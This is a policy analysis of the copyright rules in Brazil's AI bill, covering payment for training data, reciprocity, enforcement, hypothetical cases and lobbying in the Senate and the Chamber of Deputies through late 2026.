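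Payment is also subject to a reciprocity rule. Brazilian rights holders and foreign ones domiciled in Brazil qualify. Holders domiciled abroad qualify only if their country gives Brazilians equivalent protection; otherwise the bill forbids them to charge. The Rio Times describes the payment duty as stricter than the approach of the EU, Japan or the United States, so holders there would probably get nothing at first. This would limit developers' costs but make foreign works cheaper to train on than Brazilian ones.

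### Article 66: image and voice

Article 66 requires AI systems that use images, audio, voices or video of identifiable people to respect those people's personality rights under the Civil Code, whether or not they own any copyright. It mostly restates existing law and has no separate procedure for consent, refusal or payment. The Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais wants to forbid performers from signing away their voice and image permanently, limit the length of licences, and require a new payment when a company uses a digital replica.

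João Brant, the federal government's secretary for digital policy, told a hearing that the bill's provisions on deepfakes, realistic fake recordings of real people, were insufficient (Câmara dos Deputados, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2025). He suggested that the identifier in synthetic content should also show whether the person depicted had consented.

### Four cases

Article 63's exception covers a university laboratory that trains a language model on journals it subscribes to, purely to study Portuguese, and publishers can't object. The laboratory may not be a "developer", since it neither markets the model nor offers it in a service. If it released a free public chatbot, it would be a developer and would have to publish a summary. An AI company's sponsorship might count as a "link" that removes the exception. The text doesn't address what happens if the university later sells a model it trained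 for research.

Suppose a foreign company trained a music generator abroad on Brazilian songs and now sells it in Brazil. The Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais argues that the company must respect Brazilian law to offer its product in the country, wherever the training took place. Article 65 doesn't clearly provide for this. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying happened would normally apply. The composers' best argument is probably that "development" includes application, which happens in Brazil whenever someone uses the generator there. The requirement to publish a summary would be easier to enforce, because regulators could suspend the service until the company complied.

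The EU's AI Act covers training abroad only in its preamble, under which developers who sell in the EU should follow EU copyright rules wherever they trained their models. Without a similar provision, the Senate text could encourage companies to train abroad. Branco warned deputies that companies could move training to other countries without paying rights holders, and that Brazil could be left without competitive models of its own.

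The claim for payment would be weaker still if the company had trained the generator before the law took effect, because Articles 62 to 66 have no transitional rule and Brazil's constitution protects completed legal acts from later laws. The law would cover retraining after that date and perhaps also continued use, again because of the word "application". Rights holders could still sue under the 1998 act over copies made in Brazil before then.

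A Brazilian start-up that further trains an existing model on textbooks to adapt it to legal work would owe payment for the textbooks. It should not owe anything for the original training data, because article 65 requires payment from the agent that used the content. It is unclear whether the start-up's article 62 summary would have to cover that original data, as with the summary under article 30. Distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's output, is even harder to assess because, as Schirru notes, it leaves no direct connection between a protected work and the new model.

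The start-up's small size should lower the price, and articles 67 and 73 provide for lighter rules for small firms and for innovation. But those rules concern regulatory obligations and would probably not cancel a debt to a private rights holder.

If a French publisher found its books in a Brazilian developer's summary of its training data, it would probably fail the reciprocity test, because the EU doesn't require payment for training. It could still refuse future use, because article 64 has no reciprocity condition, and then offer the developer a licence. The ban on charging more naturally refers to the payment that article 65 makes compulsory than to a licence negotiated this way. The publisher could also transfer the rights to a Brazilian subsidiary, which would qualify as a holder domiciled in Brazil.

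It might also challenge the reciprocity rule in court. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, generally gives foreign authors the same rights that a country's laws give its own nationals, including rights created later. The Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais considers that the convention ranks above ordinary Brazilian legislation. Brazil could argue that payment for training is a new kind of compensation outside the treaty, but the treaty's reference to future rights weakens that argument.

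### Who would enforce these duties

The copyright section does not name an authority to enforce it or say who should write the regulation that article 62 needs. However, the bill's sanctions apply to infractions of any part of the law, so a developer that published no summary could be fined or suspended. The ANPD would probably enforce the section as residual regulator, unless a decree gave the task to another body.

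The ANPD could check whether a summary was complete, but it has no particular expertise in valuing songs. It could more easily punish a company that refused to pay anything than one that made a low offer, because the law sets no price to compare the offer with. A fine would not compensate the composer, who would still have to negotiate or sue.

The Ministry of Culture has more relevant experience. Under the 1998 act, it accredits collecting societies, and the federal government can mediate or arbitrate disputes over their charges. A decree might name the ministry as the sectoral authority for copyright, though it supervises collecting societies rather than a whole industry. The ministry could also sign an agreement with the ANPD, under which the ANPD would keep supervising the summaries and the ministry would help settle payment disputes. Under the government's companion bill, the ministry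 would help set the system's guidelines only if it had a seat on the new council.

Collecting societies would handle much of the negotiation and distribution of payments, but they couldn't be neutral supervisors because they represent rights holders. Some would probably also need new mandates. EGEDA Brasil, for which Schirru wrote, is accredited to collect for the public communication and retransmission of audiovisual works, for example, and neither is the same as training.

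Two proposals to the Chamber would make disclosure easier to enforce. The Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais wants distributors to be responsible for the summary if the developer fails to publish one, which would give regulators a company to pursue in Brazil when the developer is abroad. Schirru suggests letting rights holders ask a generative AI company whether it trained on a particular work, if the law requires detailed disclosure only for large datasets. The company would have to reply by a deadline or face penalties. He based the idea partly on Brazil's data protection law, under which the ANPD already oversees people's right to ask companies what personal data they hold.

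## Lobbying over copyright, from the Senate to the Chamber of Deputies

Musicians' societies, news publishers and the federal government want AI companies to pay for the protected works they use. Opponents have asked Congress for a wider right to mine works without payment, or for a bill with no copyright rules. The Senate mostly sided with the creators in December 2024, and the argument then moved to the Chamber of Deputies.

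### The groups and their demands

CISAC, the collecting societies' confederation, wants payment above all. A few days before the Senate vote, it published its main economic evidence, a study it had commissioned from the consultancy PMP Strategy. The study forecast that, if the rules stayed the same, generative AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue at risk by 2028. These projections are worldwide, and CISAC has an interest in the result. They also estimate what creators might lose, not how much of it a payment duty would recover. If people listen to machine-made songs instead of human ones, a licence fee for training might replace only a small part of the lost income.

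News publishers have gone further and demanded consent. Their best argument comes from a dispute with Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The company had announced new commercial terms, due to take effect on 20 November 2026, for media outlets that use its networks. According to GDA's *No congresso, debate sobre remuneração de conteúdo ganha fôlego*, an *O Globo* article of 6 November, outlets would have had to give Meta unrestricted access to everything they produced, to train and supply its AI. Associations representing newspapers (ANJ), radio and television (Abert) and magazines (Aner) took Meta to court. On 3 November a São Paulo court barred Meta from using journalistic material without permission. It also ordered the company not to block or penalise outlets that refused the terms, with a fine of R$1 million a day, up to R$100 million.

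The case shows the limits of a bare right to refuse, such as the one in article 64. A newspaper that depends on Facebook for readers can hardly use that right if doing so means losing its page. However, the publishers won this protection without an AI law, which suggests existing law already gives them some leverage.

Mecias de Jesus and Branco proposed wider exceptions for text and data mining. These would give companies by law much of what Meta's terms would have given Meta by contract. Universities with ties to AI companies would also gain from a wider exception.

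The Ministry of Culture wants stronger rights for creators than the Senate approved. President Lula's advisers see payment to creators as the bill's main advance and believe it could make Brazil a pioneer, according to GDA.

| Demand | Who has pressed for it | Position in the Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | CISAC, the Ministry of Culture, the president's advisers | Required, with no set price |
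| Consent | ANJ, Abert and Aner, in court | A right to refuse, with no procedure |
| Detailed disclosure | Schirru, for EGEDA Brasil | A summary, with the detail left to regulation |
| A wider mining exception | Mecias de Jesus, Branco | Limited to non-commercial institutions and anti-piracy work |
| No copyright rules in the bill | Senator Marcos Rogério | Rejected in practice |

### What changed in the Senate

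The Senate's drafts already contained copyright rules by 28 November 2024, when Gomes listed 17 main changes in his new substitute. Only one was about copyright, and it made copyright protection one of the law's foundations, alongside intellectual property and trade secrets. This gave rights holders a principle to cite in court, but developers could use the protection of trade secrets to limit disclosure.

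The pressure then increased quickly. Gomes's next report, on 3 December, dealt with 49 new amendments, 12 of which sought to delete or reword copyright provisions.

| Gomes's decision | Copyright amendments |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 191 (Efraim Filho) |
| Partly accepted | 151 (Marcos Rogério), 159 (Carlos Portinho), 162 (Mecias de Jesus), 185 and 187 (Izalci Lucas), 192 and 194 (Efraim Filho) |
| Rejected | 161, 168 and 178 (Mecias de Jesus), 193 (Efraim Filho) |

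His one stated reason for amendment 191 and the seven he partly accepted was that he wanted to balance the interests of the affected sectors without unduly restricting copyright. His report names the senators who proposed the amendments but no company or association, so it gives no basis for attributing any amendment to a particular lobby.

Rogério sought to remove copyright from the bill through Amendment 151. He argued that the subject was too complex for a general debate on AI and needed its own detailed analysis. Gomes recorded the amendment as partly accepted, but the copyright section stayed in the bill.

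Rogério had a point about complexity, and a separate bill could have filled gaps such as the lack of a tariff or an arbitrator. But it could also have taken years, during which developers would have kept training models and rights holders would have had only the 1998 copyright act and the courts.

### The Chamber's hearings and the 2026 delay

The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee chaired by deputy Luísa Canziani, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The committee held 12 hearings between May and September 2025. At these hearings, Branco warned about training moving abroad and João Brant criticised the deepfake provisions.

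In June 2026, Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, insisted on talks with the Senate before any vote. This mattered because the Senate decides whether to accept the Chamber's changes and can restore its own wording, including any payment clauses that deputies delete. Lobbies that want those clauses removed therefore have to persuade both houses, while lobbies that want to keep them need only the Senate, provided that the Chamber passes the bill in some form.

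When the vote was postponed until after the October elections, Startupi pointed out that companies would have no general AI law to follow in the meantime, but would immediately have to comply with the electoral court's strict rules on AI in the campaign.

The copyright debate continued on 3 August in Congress's communications council, an advisory body. The experts and government representatives there wanted the law to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). They also discussed paying journalists and other content producers for material that AI tools use, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026). Few people in the dispute would object to balancing protection with innovation, but agreeing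 on that aim doesn't settle who should pay creators or how much.

By 1 October the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

### After the elections

The order against Meta came soon after Lula won another term, and it gave the payment clauses new momentum. Ribeiro told *O Globo* that his text would explicitly provide for payment for content used at any phase of a model's development. He called training and data mining the most difficult phase. Gomes said that the court's decision would influence Congress, which now had a chance to settle the question. He didn't want to make AI businesses unviable, but thought that mining enough data amounted to a kind of use of the work. Gomes belongs to the PL, the party of Lula's defeated opponent Flávio Bolsonaro, so support for some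 form of payment crosses party lines.

The Senate text already requires payment for training, but Ribeiro's wording could clarify whether companies must also pay when their chatbots look up news articles to answer a question. His promise doesn't address how much companies would pay, or what happens when a company trains its model abroad.

*O Globo* described the bill as ready for the floor, although Ribeiro was still planning to meet Gomes the following week to agree on a text. At a business event on 11 November, he argued that ordinary legislation can't keep up with the technology and that the rules need flexible mechanisms for frequent updates (Borges, 2026, *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*). If he applied this idea to copyright, the law might state the duty to pay and leave the details to regulators. Lobbying would then continue after the law passed, at whichever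 body wrote the regulation.

The government made AI regulation a priority for the end of the year (Jornal de Brasília, *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming*, 2026). Pedro Lucas Fernandes, who leads União Brasil in the Chamber, also wanted a vote before the year ended. But a bill on competition in digital markets, the government's other priority for large technology companies, went first. Motta and the bill's rapporteur scheduled the vote for 1 December (PB Agora, *Hugo e relator acertam votação do PL das big techs*, 2026), and the Chamber has since finished voting on it (Câmara dos Deputados, *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*). The bill could help publishers in disputes like the one with Meta, because it deals with platforms' power over the businesses that depend on them.

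By 5 December there were no reports of a vote on the AI bill or of a published text from Ribeiro. Congress's ordinary session ends on 22 December, which leaves little time for the Chamber to vote and almost none for the Senate to consider any changes. The bill wouldn't lapse when the current legislature ends in January, because the Chamber's rules protect bills from the Senate. But the special committee would end, and the new Chamber might have to choose another rapporteur. JOTA's *O que esperar do governo Lula na Pauta Digital* (2026) predicted that AI regulation would return to the government's agenda in Lula's next term, with a different balance of power in Congress.

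### Would mandatory payment drive AI development abroad?

Whether a duty to pay for copyrighted works would push AI training out of Brazil depends largely on whether it covers only training done in the country or every model sold there. Suppose two companies each earn R$20 million a year in Brazil from a chatbot for lawyers. One trained its model in São Paulo and pays R$1 million a year for the textbooks it used. The other trained its model abroad on the same books. If the law covers only training in Brazil, the second company avoids a payment equal to 5% of its revenue and can still sell to the same customers. The first would then have a good reason to move its next training run abroad. If the law covers every model sold in Brazil, both companies must pay, wherever they train.

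The Senate text doesn't clearly cover foreign training, so Branco's warning is serious. The risk falls mainly on Brazilian start-ups and on companies that adapt existing models locally. The largest American and Chinese developers already train their main models elsewhere, so Brazil wouldn't lose that training. A duty tied to sales would add to their cost of doing business in Brazil, but the market is large, and they would probably leave only if the cost were very high.

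A company could also stay in Brazil and avoid payment by leaving Brazilian works out of its training data. Meta made a similar choice in Canada, where it blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in response to a 2023 law to make large platforms pay for news. Google instead agreed to pay C$100 million a year. The Canadian law was about links to news, not AI training. If a developer did the same with Brazilian content, its models might have less information about Brazil, and Brazilian creators would receive nothing. The bill's reciprocity rule gives developers more reason to exclude Brazilian works.

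The claim that payment would sustain creative work is strongest for journalism. A developer can train on a novel once, but a chatbot that answers questions about current events needs new reporting every day. If AI answers take away the readers who pay for that reporting, the chatbot will have less reporting to draw on. Payment for each use could give publishers a regular income, and developers would find it harder to avoid by moving abroad because the use takes place in Brazil.
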